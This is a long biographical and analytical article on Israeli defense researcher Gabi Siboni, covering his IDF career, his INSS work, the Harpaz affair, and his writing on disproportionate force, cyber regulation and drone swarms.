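# Gabi Siboni: Military Career, Research Posts and Main Publications

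## How did Gabi Siboni move from army officer to defense researcher?

Gabi Siboni is an Israeli engineer, defense researcher and colonel in the reserves of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). He is now chief executive of the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), a policy institute founded in 2017, according to its profile of him, *Colonel (res.) Prof. Gabi Siboni*. From 2006 to 2020 he headed the military and cyber programs at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv.

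Siboni moved gradually from the army to research. He left regular service in 1986 but served as a reserve officer for at least twenty more years. In 2006 he was chief of staff of a division in wartime and also took up his post at INSS. After that, he combined research, army work and private consulting.

### Regular service, 1975 to 1986

BnF's *Notice de personne* (2019), the French national library's author record for Siboni, lists his birth year as 1957. He enlisted in 1975 and joined the Golani Brigade, a standing IDF infantry brigade that has done much of its fighting on Israel's northern border. Most of his regular service involved Lebanon. In March 1978 he led a platoon in the Litani operation, a week-long invasion of southern Lebanon up to the Litani River, aimed at the Palestinian armed groups based there. By the 1982 Lebanon War, when Israeli forces reached Beirut, he was commanding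 a company.

His last regular command was the brigade's reconnaissance unit, Sayeret Golani, which scouts ahead of the brigade and carries out raids. He led it against guerrillas in southern Lebanon. Ynetnews' *Top Netanyahu pick for national security adviser*, an April 2026 profile, dates this command to the years of the "security zone", the strip of Lebanese territory that Israel held from 1985 to 2000. If that is right and he left in 1986, he commanded the unit at the start of that period.

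Ynetnews also reports that he reached the rank of major during "mandatory service". The phrase can't be literal, because compulsory service for men lasts about three years. His eleven years in uniform and his final rank indicate that he signed on for longer, so he probably left the regular army as a major.

### Reserve posts and the rank of colonel

Siboni left the regular army as a major and later signed articles as a colonel. He earned two promotions after 1986, first to lieutenant colonel and then to colonel. The Israeli army keeps many of its former combat officers on reserve duty, calls them up for training and war, and relies on them to fill out its wartime headquarters. Rank largely follows the post, so a reservist who takes on a bigger job can be promoted, as a regular officer can.

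In the reserves, Siboni was chief of staff of the Golani Brigade and then of a division under Northern Command, the regional headquarters responsible for the Lebanese and Syrian fronts. The chief of staff of a brigade or division runs its headquarters, coordinating intelligence, operations and supply and turning the commander's decisions into orders. The job is separate from that of the IDF chief of staff, the general who commands the whole military. Siboni held the division post during the 2006 Lebanon War, a 34-day conflict between Israel and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. He probably became a lieutenant colonel with the brigade job and a colonel with the division job, but neither JISS nor Ynetnews gives dates for the promotions.

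Accounts of the rest differ. Ynetnews places both chief-of-staff posts in the reserves. The journalist Itamar Segal, who interviewed Siboni in May 2026, lists the brigade post right after the reconnaissance command, as if Siboni had moved directly from one to the other. Segal (2026), in *אני שליח של העם שבשדות* ("I am an emissary of the people in the fields"), was summarizing the career in two sentences, so Ynetnews is the better guide here. Siboni also worked as a senior planner, for Northern Command in some accounts and for the IDF as a whole in others. These may well have been successive jobs.

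Al-Monitor, a news site on the Middle East, called Siboni a retired colonel in December 2014, while JISS describes him as a colonel in the reserves. JISS's description is more exact because he earned the rank in reserve service.

### Engineering, geography and the title of professor

According to JISS, Siboni holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in engineering from Tel Aviv University and a doctorate in geographic information systems from Ben-Gurion University. These computer systems store, analyze and map data about places, such as roads, slopes, lines of sight and buildings, and are useful for planning ground operations. JISS gives neither the years of the degrees nor the branch of engineering, which leaves the two decades between 1986 and 2006 as the least clear part of his career. Ynetnews calls him an engineer by profession, but the profiles include little else about how he earned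 a living before INSS.

None of Siboni's three degrees is in strategy, history or political science. He came to the study of war as a practitioner with technical training, which matters a little for reading his work.

*Prof. Gabi Siboni*, a profile from the Israel Center for Grand Strategy (ICGS), where he is also a fellow, attributes his title of "professor" to a separate post as associate professor at Francisco de Vitoria University (UFV), a private university in Madrid. The profile also says he co-founded UFV's program in cybersecurity management. UFV's *University Degree in Cibersecurity Management* describes a four-year undergraduate degree in the Faculty of Law, Business and Government, with 60 new places and a curriculum that combines network security, programming, law and business organization. UFV says it is the first university in Spain to offer such a degree. Its description names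 no founders, so the claim that Siboni co-founded the program rests on the ICGS profile.

The significance of Siboni's title of associate professor depends on whether it translates the Spanish *profesor asociado*. An American associate professor normally holds a senior and often permanent post, while a *profesor asociado* is typically a practitioner who teaches part-time alongside a main job elsewhere. ICGS uses only the English term, but Siboni has lectured at UFV part-time, which fits the Spanish sense better. In either sense, the title relates to teaching cybersecurity management and is not evidence of academic standing in military strategy, the field in which most Israeli readers encounter it.

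### INSS: two programs, two journals and a conference

INSS is a research institute affiliated with Tel Aviv University. It took its present name and form in 2006, when it absorbed the university's Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies, and Siboni joined around that time. Its researchers, many of them former officers and officials, write for policymakers and the press as much as for other scholars. They publish short commentaries within days of an event, longer memoranda, and articles in the institute's own journals.

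His early work there grew out of the 2006 war, in which he had just served. The government had appointed a commission under a retired judge, Eliyahu Winograd, to examine how Israel's leaders and army had handled the war, and it issued its interim report in April 2007. Siboni (2007) attacked the report that June in *הסמכות והאחריות הפיקודית בצה"ל* ("Command Authority and Responsibility in the IDF"). He thought that most of its conclusions on decision-making rested on a simplistic picture of how people reach decisions. His main target was a passage saying that professionals owe their highest loyalty to their profession and role, and only after that to their superiors or organization. Siboni called this a far-reaching position on command authority. It would understandably alarm a staff officer because, read literally, it seems to invite subordinates to set their professional judgment above orders.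 Siboni also had a stake in the commission's findings, having run a division's headquarters during the war. He attacked the commission again in June 2008, and later that year published the short essay on disproportionate force that made him known abroad.

Siboni's publications suggest that he began researching cyber matters after his appointment at INSS, although Segal writes that he turned to the field before it. His known INSS articles up to 2010 deal with Lebanon, Gaza and the West Bank. The first on cyberspace, about its use by terrorist organizations, dates from December 2011. He may have worked on computer security as a consultant before he wrote about it.

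He later headed two programs, listed in INSS's *Gabi Siboni* as the Program on Military and Strategic Affairs and the Program on Cyber Security. The first dealt with the IDF's wars, doctrine and force buildup, which is the planning, equipping and training of an army as distinct from its use in war. The second dealt with attacks on computer networks and the state's role in defending those networks. Heading a program meant writing much of its output, and writing it quickly. When Al-Monitor profiled him in December 2014, his latest paper, on the cyber conflict between the United States and North Korea, had come out that week, days after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony Pictures hack. He also edited books, including a 2017 volume with Kobi Michael and Anat Kurz on the fifty years since the 1967 war.

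He founded and edited the programs' journal, *Military and Strategic Affairs*, which first appeared in April 2009 and came out three times a year. *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security* replaced it in January 2017. ICGS credits him with founding two journals, but they could as fairly be counted as one that changed its name and narrowed its subject, since the original plan was simply to rename it. The journals gave Israeli writing on military technology a regular outlet in English. Siboni also published his own work in them, and he wrote or co-wrote an article in each of the first seven issues of *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*, from January 2017 to May 2019. House journals of policy institutes often work this way, but his articles there did not need an independent editor's approval, which is relevant when assessing his publication list.

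The cyber program's most visible product was a series of conferences in Washington that brought Israeli and American officials together. Al-Monitor announced the first for April 2015, with Siboni in the chair. INSS organized it with American partners, including the Cyber Security Forum Initiative. The expected speakers included Ann Barron-DiCamillo, who directed the US government's computer emergency team, and the Israeli side was to send people from the IDF's computer service directorate and from the economy and energy ministries. At the May 2016 meeting, under the name DCOI, the keynote speakers were more senior:

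- Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency
- Alejandro Mayorkas, then deputy secretary of homeland security
- David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA
- Richard Clarke, a former White House coordinator for security
- Shawn Henry, a former assistant director of the FBI's cyber division

Israeli state agencies and private companies from across the United States supported the 2016 event. A research institute hosted it, and representatives of two governments and an industry met there.

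### Work for the army and for private clients

During the INSS years Siboni was also deputy head and chief methodologist of the IDF's research center for force deployment and buildup. Moshe Givati, a military historian and reserve colonel, mentions the center in passing in *שני גדודים, אמת אחת?* ("Two battalions, one truth?"), published in the IDF's journal *Maarachot*. He places it within the army's doctrine and training apparatus and credits it with a 2008 collection of essays on the 2006 war. At the center, Siboni developed concepts for fighting in densely populated areas, for cyber defense and cyber warfare, and for what the IDF calls cognitive warfare, the effort to influence what enemies and foreign publics believe. He also developed methods for simulating military operations on computers.

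Siboni's third line of work was with G. Bina, a consulting firm that advises on security and cybersecurity. Its clients are identified only by category: large Israeli companies, including infrastructure and defense firms; government, military and intelligence agencies; and one institution that forms part of India's financial-market infrastructure. These descriptions read like the firm's own marketing and give no contracts, sums or dates. JISS broadly confirms them, describing Siboni as a senior consultant to the IDF, other Israeli security organizations and the security industry. In 2016 he developed a method at the firm for assessing an organization's cyber defenses and then described it in a trade magazine.

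Siboni therefore advised some of the bodies that his research assessed. In July 2015 he published an INSS paper on the creation of an IDF cyber command, and in March 2018 another on the army's cognitive effort. His duties at the IDF center included writing the concepts on the latter subject. He also wrote about India's cyber forces in 2015 for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian policy institute. His firm had an Indian client, though possibly not yet in that year. Such overlap is not unusual in Israel, where few people know these subjects and the reserve system keeps researchers in uniform for part of the year. It gave him access that an outside academic would lack, but it also meant that he was sometimes judging his own work when he assessed the army's ideas. Readers could not learn this from the INSS papers.

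### The Harpaz affair

In the summer of 2010, Siboni's closeness to the army's senior ranks drew him into a political scandal. The government was about to choose a successor to the IDF chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, who was on very bad terms with the defense minister, Ehud Barak. A document began to circulate that supposedly set out Barak's plan to promote one candidate, Major General Yoav Gallant. Channel 2 television made it public on August 6, and it turned out to be a forgery, according to the Israeli daily Israel Hayom. The affair was named after Boaz Harpaz, a lieutenant colonel in the reserves.

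According to Ynetnews, Siboni received the document from Gadi Eisenkot, then a major general and later chief of staff, and Erez Weiner, Ashkenazi's aide. Siboni then passed it through an intermediary to the journalist Amnon Abramovich for publication. He testified to the police about this.

Israel's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, took up the case in late October 2010, partly because of the police investigation's findings. The State Comptroller's *דוח ביקורת על פרשת "מסמך הרפז"* (2013) ("Audit report on the 'Harpaz document' affair") was published in January 2013 and covers Siboni's role in detail, according to Ynetnews. The comptroller concluded that Harpaz had forged the document himself, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Harpaz acted alone in document forgery scandal'*. This ruled out two rival theories, that Ashkenazi had ordered the forgery and that the document was genuine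 and came from a senior aide to Barak. Druckman's *State Comptroller finds misconduct in Harpaz affair* reported that the comptroller found official misconduct but no attempted coup against the army's leadership. The comptroller criticized Ashkenazi for letting Weiner collect information on Barak, and also criticized Barak.

None of these accounts implicates Siboni in the forgery. They do establish that a general and the chief of staff's aide each gave an INSS researcher a document about the army's most sensitive appointment, and that he helped make it public. INSS continued to employ him for another decade.

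### The departure in 2020

Siboni left INSS in 2020, according to his JISS and ICGS profiles, which give no reason. Ynetnews paraphrases him as saying he was "shown the door" and reports no reply from INSS. This is only his account, and nothing in the profiles confirms or refutes it.

The date matters because several institutions never updated their pages. *Gabi Siboni*, a page from the Washington Institute, an American policy institute that published some of his work, still lists him as head of both INSS programs, as does INSS's own page. The French record is also old, but it shows its date, so readers can see its age.

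| Profile | Date | Position at INSS | Position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Monitor | December 2014 | Head of the cyber program | None listed |
| BnF | July 2019 | Director of both programs | None listed |
| INSS | Undated, out of date | Senior research fellow, head of both programs | None listed |
| The Washington Institute | Undated, out of date | Senior research fellow, director of both programs | Colonel in the reserves |
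| ICGS | Undated, after 2020 | Director of both programs, 2006–2020 | Fellow at ICGS, researcher at JISS and the Misgav Institute |
| JISS | Current in late 2026 | Director of both programs, 2006–2020 | Chief executive of JISS |

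## What has Siboni argued about how Israel should use force?

Siboni has argued since 2008 that Israel should answer attacks with fast, heavy force and should not let small attacks wear it down. His view of when to use force has changed. In 2008 he wanted Israel to use it after an attack. By 2019 he also favored limited, often covert strikes between wars, and since the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, he has wanted Israel to act before a threat matures.

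### The 2008 essay on disproportionate force

INSS published Siboni's essay "Disproportionate Force" in early October 2008. In the 2006 war, Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets into northern Israel, and the IDF never stopped the short-range ones. Their launchers are small, cheap and easy to hide in an orchard or a house, so an army that hunts them one by one probably can't destroy them fast enough.

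In a passage reproduced by Daily Alert, a digest of news and commentary on Israel, Siboni raised two problems. Israel might slide into a war of attrition on the Lebanese border like the one already under way around Gaza, and the IDF had to decide how to respond to a large-scale conflict in either place. For both, he proposed reversing the usual priorities by making a disproportionate strike at the enemy's weak points the main effort and the hunt for launchers secondary.

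In Lebanon, the weak points included Hezbollah's military capabilities, economic interests and "the centers of civilian power", according to Daily Alert. Siboni argued that the closer Hezbollah and the Lebanese government were, the more of the state's own infrastructure Israel should hit. He expected decision-makers in Beirut and Damascus to remember the long, expensive reconstruction, which would strengthen deterrence and make hostilities less likely for an extended period. He applied the same reasoning to Gaza. The rockets would stop when the enemy accepted a ceasefire, so a quick, heavy blow should also shorten the war.

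Later events gave this theory mixed support. The Lebanese border stayed mostly quiet from 2006 to 2023, but Gaza saw major and very destructive rounds of fighting in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. The quiet in Lebanon may also have other explanations, such as Hezbollah's long involvement in the Syrian civil war. Siboni later gave much of the credit for the quiet to a different policy, the campaign between wars.

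### Eisenkot and the "Dahiya doctrine"

The name "Dahiya doctrine" comes from Gadi Eisenkot, who then headed Northern Command. The Dahiya is a southern district of Beirut where Hezbollah had its headquarters, and Israel bombed it heavily in 2006. In an interview with the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Eisenkot promised to do the same to every village from which anyone fired on Israel. INSS's *The IDF's New Response Policy vis-à-vis Hizbollah* treats the interview and Siboni's essay as separate contributions to one debate, alongside a newspaper article by Amos Harel and a forthcoming piece by Giora Eiland, a retired general.

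The interview and the essay appeared within days of each other, so neither looks like a response to the other. The ideas had probably circulated in and around Northern Command since the war, and Siboni had served in one of its divisions. But Siboni was a researcher recommending a policy, while Eisenkot commanded the front and described an approved plan, so the essay is good evidence of how some Israeli officers were thinking and much weaker evidence of what the army had ordered. The IDF has never published a doctrine under the Dahiya name.

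### The Goldstone report and the legal objection

Less than three months after the essay appeared, Israel went to war in Gaza. Israel refused to cooperate with the fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up under the South African judge Richard Goldstone. In its September 2009 report, the mission quoted Siboni at length, together with Eisenkot and Eiland, to show the thinking behind the Dahiya doctrine. It declined to decide whether these writings had directly influenced Israeli officers. It based its conclusion on the destruction it had seen in Gaza, which appeared to match what the three men had prescribed.

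This finding is narrower than the common claim that Siboni's essay guided the Gaza war. It establishes only that the campaign resembled what the essay described, which could have happened without the essay influencing it. Goldstone retreated on a related point in April 2011, writing in The Washington Post that Israeli investigations indicated no policy of intentionally targeting civilians. The mission's other three members stood by the report.

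"Disproportionate" has more than one meaning in the legal argument. Cannizzaro's legal study of the 2006 war notes that many states at the UN Security Council condemned Israel's action as disproportionate but still called it self-defense. They were comparing the whole response with the attack that provoked it. The law of war applies a different test to a single strike, forbidding it if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In the passage that the mission quoted, Siboni called for force "disproportionate to the enemy's actions and the threat it poses". A response can be disproportionate in that sense and still consist of individually lawful strikes.

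His choice of targets is harder to defend. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A civilian object becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries missiles may qualify, but a bank or ministry does not qualify merely because its loss would make leaders regret the war. *The Second Lebanon War*, a journal article on proportionality in the 2006 war, warns against confusing disproportionate harm with unnecessary or intentional harm. By that test, the main legal problem with Siboni's essay is intentional harm, although its title refers to disproportionate force.

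Israeli officials have answered mainly by disputing the facts. Eisenkot said of the Lebanese villages, "In our mind, these are not civilian villages but army bases", in effect claiming that Hezbollah had turned them into military objectives. Israel's foreign ministry argued in 2009 that the IDF had attacked only military targets in Gaza and that Hamas had placed its fighters among civilians. This is a serious answer where fighters do use a building, but it does little to justify attacks on economic targets chosen to make war more damaging.

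Siboni's later articles discuss law more explicitly but are little more sympathetic to lawyers. According to JISS's summary, he considers siege a lawful tool of war "when consistent with international law" and places final responsibility on commanders in the field. In another JISS article, from 2026, he complained of "legal encroachment on the battlefield".

### The campaign between wars

By 2019 Eisenkot had retired as chief of staff, and he and Siboni were writing together. Their article of September 4, the Washington Institute's *The Campaign Between Wars*, explains a policy that Israel had already followed for years, mostly against Iran and its allies in Syria and Lebanon. Traditionally, they wrote, the IDF had either prepared for war or fought one. The campaign between wars added offensive action in the intervals, often clandestine and heavily dependent on intelligence. They gave it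 three goals:

- to delay war and deter enemies by steadily weakening their force buildup
- to strengthen the legitimacy of Israel's use of force and damage the enemy's, partly by exposing secret military activity that breaks international law
- to create the best conditions for the IDF if war comes anyway

Influence operations are useful for the second goal. Besides destroying a missile workshop's equipment in an air strike, Israel can publish evidence of the workshop to embarrass the government that hosts it. The article groups such "cognitive warfare" with covert action and economic and political pressure.

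Any of these strikes could start the war that the campaign is meant to delay. Eisenkot and Siboni acknowledged this and described a strict risk assessment for planned operations. They also called the campaign a main factor in the long quiet in the north and recommended it to other countries as a "proven operational concept". Eisenkot had commanded the army for four of those years, so he was partly assessing his own work.

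Other researchers questioned whether the campaign between wars was new and how well it worked. *Campaign between Wars* (2023), a memorandum from Siboni's former institute, INSS, quotes the article and sets out to examine each claim. Itai Shapira pointed out in Small Wars Journal in January 2022 that Israel had used preventive campaigns for decades, against nuclear programs and by assassinating terrorist leaders. He saw their use against emerging conventional threats as the new element. Citrinowicz, in *Has Israel's campaign between wars reached impasse*, concluded that strikes could delay Iran's entrenchment in Syria but not prevent it. Delay was one of the stated goals, so this criticism does not refute the whole case, but it does undercut the larger hope of defeating Iran's project there.

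The October 7 attack damaged the argument more. The 2019 article credited the campaign with "a robust period of security and prosperity", especially since the 2014 Gaza war, and mentioned development in the south. Hamas used those years to prepare. In *How Israel Can Defend Itself in the Future*, Schanzer says that the strategy helped give rise to the disaster, but that the intelligence and precision airpower the IDF honed through it were also key to later successes against Hezbollah and Iran.

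### The 2019 guidelines

A month after the article, Eisenkot and Siboni (2019) published a much longer work, *Guidelines for Israel's National Security Strategy*. Israel lacked a written strategy covering diplomacy, the economy and society as well as the army, and the two proposed one as private authors. Israel Hayom reported in *Is it time for Israel to codify its national security strategy* (2019) that they wanted to start a public debate and equip future decision-makers.

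Eisenkot and Siboni combined a defensive national strategy with an offensive military one. Israel would prefer political tools and try to prevent or postpone war, but once war began, the IDF would quickly move the fighting onto enemy territory. They based this approach on the idea, taken from Zeev Jabotinsky's 1923 essay "The Iron Wall," that Israel's enemies will negotiate only after they conclude that they cannot achieve their goals by force.

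The military response has four parts: deterrence, intelligence superiority, defense and victory. "Intelligence superiority" replaces the older Israeli term "detection", because short-range rockets and guerrilla attacks need little preparation and leave few signs to detect. "Victory" replaces "military decision", which means destroying an enemy's ability to fight. The authors use "military decision" only for the tactical and operational levels. They define victory as Israel achieving the war's objectives and the enemy accepting Israel's terms under duress, because the enemy's leaders see that they would otherwise lose the assets on which their rule depends.

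That definition clearly draws on the 2008 essay, since it still directs pressure at leaders and what they value. But the authors now added the conditions that fire be based on precise intelligence and that force preserve Israel's legitimacy. They also claimed less for deterrence than the 2008 essay had. They wrote that it had worked against states that wanted to destroy Israel, but that its effect on limited operations, and on terrorism in particular, had been "very small".

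Eisenkot and Siboni listed four circumstances that could justify a campaign:

- a severe enemy attack
- a preemptive war, given early warning and a high level of certainty that the enemy means to attack
- damage to an enemy's force buildup
- reprisal for an earlier operation

The paper argued that leaders should treat limited campaigns as a last resort and not go to war after every attack. It used the example of Gaza, where Israel could bring down Hamas's government only by occupying the whole territory. Israel would then have to provide for the population and fight a long campaign against what remained of the armed groups. Finding an outside party to take over would be "difficult, if not impossible". Siboni has since called for temporary military rule there.

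The guidelines cover cyber operations for both defense and attack. For defense, the security services would work with the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the civilian cyber agency, and the IDF would have more authority to set priorities in an emergency. For attack, the guidelines list strikes in cyberspace and "offensive psychological operations" among the means of victory, along with ground maneuver and air strikes. They also describe influence as a major enemy weapon, aimed at divisions within Israeli society and at the country's standing abroad.

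Eisenkot and Siboni attributed good early warning in the West Bank to the IDF's permanent presence there and wrote that Gaza and Lebanon showed how hard it was to get the same results from a distance. The weakness they identified proved disastrous four years later, though they did not predict an invasion from Gaza.

### After October 7: from containment to prevention

In an article that predates the war, judging by its place in the JISS archive, Siboni objected that Hamas was immune from Israeli strikes as long as it fired no rockets from Gaza. After October 7 he broadened this objection into a general position. In JISS's *From the "Iron Wall" to "Peace Through Strength"*, he and Erez Winner (also spelled Weiner), a former aide to Ashkenazi, kept Jabotinsky's iron wall but rejected containment, the practice of tolerating a threat while limiting the harm it does.

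His autumn 2026 article, "Israel's New National Security Strategy in Light of the War of Redemption", uses the government's name for the war that began on October 7. JISS summarizes the strategy as a shift from containment and threat management to prevention, initiative and denying enemies their capabilities. Siboni also welcomes more independence in force buildup, as well as alliances that widen Israel's freedom of action. He says the strategy requires reform of the intelligence bodies to encourage critical thinking.

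The strategy he discusses is almost certainly the one Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu issued on October 18, 2026, since the themes match closely. *Israel's National Security Concept* (2026), IMRA's unofficial English translation, gives the strategy's ten principles, which differ from the 2019 guidelines mostly in emphasis.

| Subject | Eisenkot and Siboni, 2019 | Netanyahu, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
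| Overall approach | Defensive strategy, offensive military action | Prevention and attack before containment and defense |
| Preemptive attack | One option, given warning and high certainty | Constant readiness, including against emerging threats |
| Postponing war | A fundamental principle | Absent from the ten principles |
| Enemy intentions | Intelligence should recognize them | Intelligence should track them, but Israel should not rely on them |
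| Territory | Defensible borders, control of the Jordan Valley | Buffer zones as needed |
| Victory | The enemy accepts Israel's terms | Breaking the enemy's strength and its belief that it can pose a real threat |
| Influence operations | Defense at all times, psychological attack in war | Shaping perceptions abroad, with AI among the tools |

The 2019 guidelines already included preemptive war and strikes on an enemy's buildup, but the threshold for striking changed in 2026. If Israel cannot trust its reading of an enemy's intentions, a growing arsenal may be reason enough to strike. Siboni had written in an earlier 2026 article for JISS that intentions are easy to misread and even easier to fake. Striking on the basis of arsenals alone would mean more frequent wars, including wars against enemies who would not have attacked.

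The principle on deterrence also resembles the 2008 essay. Netanyahu bases deterrence on "precise and massive fire" and on disrupting "military and civilian systems". The wording is too brief to show which civilian systems he means, and nothing in it indicates that Siboni was the source. But it raises the same legal question as before, now in a government document. The BESA Center's *The Challenge of Formulating Israel's First Official National Security Strategy* likewise describes right-wing commentators after October 7 as favoring "assertive, disproportionate coercion", and contrasts this with an older expectation that politics would eventually settle the conflict.

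Critics disagree with Siboni about the lessons of October 7. Hayman (2026) argued in *The "New" National Security Concept*, published at INSS six days before Netanyahu's document, that the old concept might have prevented the attack had Israel implemented it properly. If so, the failure was in execution, and a new doctrine is the wrong remedy. Siboni partly concedes the point by calling for intelligence reform, because a preventive strategy depends even more on accurate intelligence than a defensive one.

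The new strategy's standing is also uncertain. JISS describes it as an attempt to turn the war's lessons into "binding policy", but the published text bears only Netanyahu's name and has no mechanism to bind later governments. Opposition leader Yair Lapid dismissed it as an election maneuver, according to Israelnetz's *Netanjahu stellt Sicherheitsdoktrin vor* (2026).

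## What has Siboni written on cyber defense, AI and autonomous weapons?

Siboni's cyber studies deal mainly with how the state should protect civilian networks. He has written less about autonomous weapons, mostly in a short article in 2014 and a much more detailed one in 2026. In both fields, he wants Israel to build offensive capabilities alongside its defenses.

### A national cyber strategy

In March 2016 Siboni and Ofer Assaf outlined a strategy for the whole country in INSS's *Guidelines for a National Cyber Strategy*. Israel had set up an information security authority in 2002 and a National Cyber Bureau in 2012, but it had no strategy to tie their work to that of the army, the police and the economy. Siboni and Assaf identified five matters that a government has to decide:

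- how far the state is responsible for protecting the security and privacy of the private sector
- how far it should make civilian organizations, many of which run critical infrastructure, adopt particular defenses
- how much information about civilian activity online it may store for defensive purposes
- what cyber capabilities it should build, and how it should use them
- how it will secure the infrastructure that the strategy needs over time

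Protection and privacy conflict here, because a state that defends private networks will want to see what happens on them. Bob reported in *Top expert*, a Jerusalem Post article about Siboni's next study, that an attempt to pass a general cyber law stalled in 2018, partly over privacy.

Siboni and Assaf wrote that the main goal of cyber defense was to keep the country functioning. A less obvious goal was to let Israel's leaders order operations against an enemy without fearing the damage a retaliatory cyberattack would do at home. They distinguished three kinds of attack. An advanced persistent threat is an intrusion deep into an organization's computers, and stopping one requires tools that can detect methods nobody has seen before. A superficial attack defaces a website or floods it with traffic, so the remedy is spare bandwidth and a backup host. An infrastructure attack damages hardware,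 and to counter it they wanted a national laboratory capability and, for the most sensitive systems, equipment made in Israel. They assumed that a determined attacker would get through any defense, so they gave recovery as much weight as prevention.

Their advice on attack is more troubling. They wanted the security services to include cyberattacks in their operational plans but never rely on them alone. They wrote that an effective attack could be simple, that Israel could launch it through proxies without taking responsibility, and that it could hit targets that were neither military nor part of the national infrastructure. According to INSS's summary, the guidelines leave out the legal side, which matters most here. Blocking a shop's website for an hour probably falls below what the law of war counts as an attack, but disabling a hospital's computers can kill patients, and the principle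 of distinction applies to it as it does to bombing.

### Regulating private companies

*Regulation in Cyberspace* (Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla, 2019), the cyber study with the most detailed proposals, appeared in Hebrew in October 2018 and in English in April 2019. It started from a market failure in which customers and investors reward companies far more for new technology than for protecting it, so companies spend too little on protection. Attackers then use those companies to get into more important systems. The study covered the United States, the European Union, Britain, France, Germany and Israel, and found no country that systematically looked for such risks to national security at an early stage.

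Ido Sivan-Sevilla was then writing a doctorate on the regulation of cyber and privacy risks. He and Siboni looked for a model in nuclear energy and environmental protection, where private firms create much of the risk and are also the first line of defense against it. They chose Israel's environmental rules as the better foundation.

Their model has three layers. The IDF, the Shin Bet (the domestic security service), the Mossad and the police would regulate themselves. Binding rules would cover organizations whose failure could seriously harm national security, and incentives would encourage other firms to protect themselves. The binding rules apply to five categories:

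| Category | Examples | Proposed supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense industries and sensitive facilities | Arms manufacturers | The defense establishment's security directorate |
| Critical infrastructure | Organizations on an official list, open to periodic review | The National Cyber Directorate and the Shin Bet |
| Other essential services | Hospitals, banks, traffic lights, election systems | Each sector's own regulator, with outside experts |
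| Ordinary businesses | Firms that apply for or renew a business license | The National Cyber Directorate and sector regulators |
| Central points in the network | Internet hosts, software that clears credit card payments | The state maps the points, and contractors check quality |

The rule for ordinary businesses is the most original. A firm seeking a license would have to check whether a cyberattack on it could harm national security. If the firm met certain standards, it would also have to submit a "cyber resilience review" before getting the license. Siboni had already proposed this with Assaf in 2016. The rule has the practical advantage of using an existing law at a time when the government could not pass a new one.

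But it also has that law's weaknesses. Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla themselves called for stronger enforcement because compliance was poor. Israel's licensing law also developed around matters such as sanitation, safety and the environment, and it covers only listed kinds of business, so a software company whose failure would affect hundreds of customers may not need a license. The category for central points would cover some of these companies, but only after officials had identified them.

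The incentives depend on one another. A law would require every organization to report significant attacks. Insurers could use the reports to estimate risks and price policies, and the state would guarantee them against a mass attack that produced too many claims at once. Tax breaks would reward firms that installed adequate protection, and firms that shared information about threats would be exempt from liability for sharing it. Self-regulation is the least developed layer. The study recommends only that the government evaluate whether an independent unit is needed to audit the army and the security services, which hold some of the country's most sensitive data.

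Siboni had a commercial interest in this field. The author note in *The Role of the State in the Private Sector Cybersecurity Challenge* (Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla, 2018) discloses that he was chief executive of the consulting firm G. Bina. Under the proposed model, certified specialists would prepare the resilience reviews, so firms like his stood to gain business. Environmental regulation also commonly requires expert reviews. His interest does not make the proposal wrong, but readers of the full study needed the same disclosure.

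### The G. Bina assessment and the 2023 book

At G. Bina, Siboni worked on the same problem for a single organization. Siboni (2017), in *An Analytical Framework for Cybersecurity Assessment*, argued that an organization can't tell where to invest until it knows whether its defenses work against the threats it faces. His method has three phases:

1. Map the threats to the organization and assess the maturity of its controls, meaning how well developed and reliable its protective measures are.
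2. Compare the controls with the threats.
3. Produce a list of actions and investments in order of priority.

The comparison is the useful step because it shows priorities that an average score would not. A hospital might have good defenses on average but poor backups. If its most likely attackers are criminals who lock up data and demand a ransom, it should improve its backups first. The result is only as good as the estimate of the threats, which is usually the hardest part to get right.

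Siboni wrote *Israel and the Cyber Threat* (Oxford University Press, 2023) with Charles Freilich, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, and Matthew Cohen. Its subtitle, *How the Startup Nation Became a Global Cyber Power*, summarizes its thesis. The book carries more academic weight than the articles in Siboni's own journals because a university press sends manuscripts to outside reviewers. However, Freilich is the first of the three authors, and Siboni's share of the work is hard to isolate.

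### An early position on autonomous weapons

Siboni and Eshpar (2014) wrote *Dilemmas in the Use of Autonomous Weapons* in response to the debate of 2013, when a coalition of nongovernmental organizations began a campaign to ban "killer robots" and states agreed to discuss such weapons at the UN in Geneva. They expected the weapons to face problems of moral and legal legitimacy as well as technical ones, and they urged decision-makers to prepare for both through a broad public discussion.

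Siboni and Eshpar predicted that weapons would grow more autonomous over the coming decades and fundamentally change military conflict. They treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A weapon may find its own way to a target that a person has chosen, search for targets and wait for approval, or do everything itself. Siboni cited their article twelve years later to argue that a debate confined to fully autonomous killing machines misses most of the problem.

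### What a swarm is and why Siboni wants one

JISS published Siboni and Erez Winner's *The Future Battlefield Is Here* in the summer of 2026, by which time the war in Ukraine had made cheap drones a central weapon. They describe a swarm as a group of unmanned systems that share information, divide tasks, exchange roles and keep working after losses. A hundred drones with a hundred separate pilots are not a swarm, because each depends on its own operator and none takes over when another fails.

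On land, one robot in a swarm might scout while others carry munitions, relay communications, and bring supplies or evacuate the wounded. Siboni and Winner expect similar swarms in the air, at sea and underwater. They think the hardest to defend against would be a "swarm of swarms" that combines all of these under one command network, because the threats would arrive from several directions at different speeds.

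Cheap drones give the attacker an economic advantage. A drone that costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can hit an armored vehicle, and a defender who answers each one with an expensive missile will run out of money or missiles first. As examples of what cheap systems can do, the JISS article cites Ukraine's unmanned boats, which forced the Russian fleet out of parts of the Black Sea, and the small improvised drones that Hamas used on October 7 to damage Israeli surveillance equipment before its ground attack.

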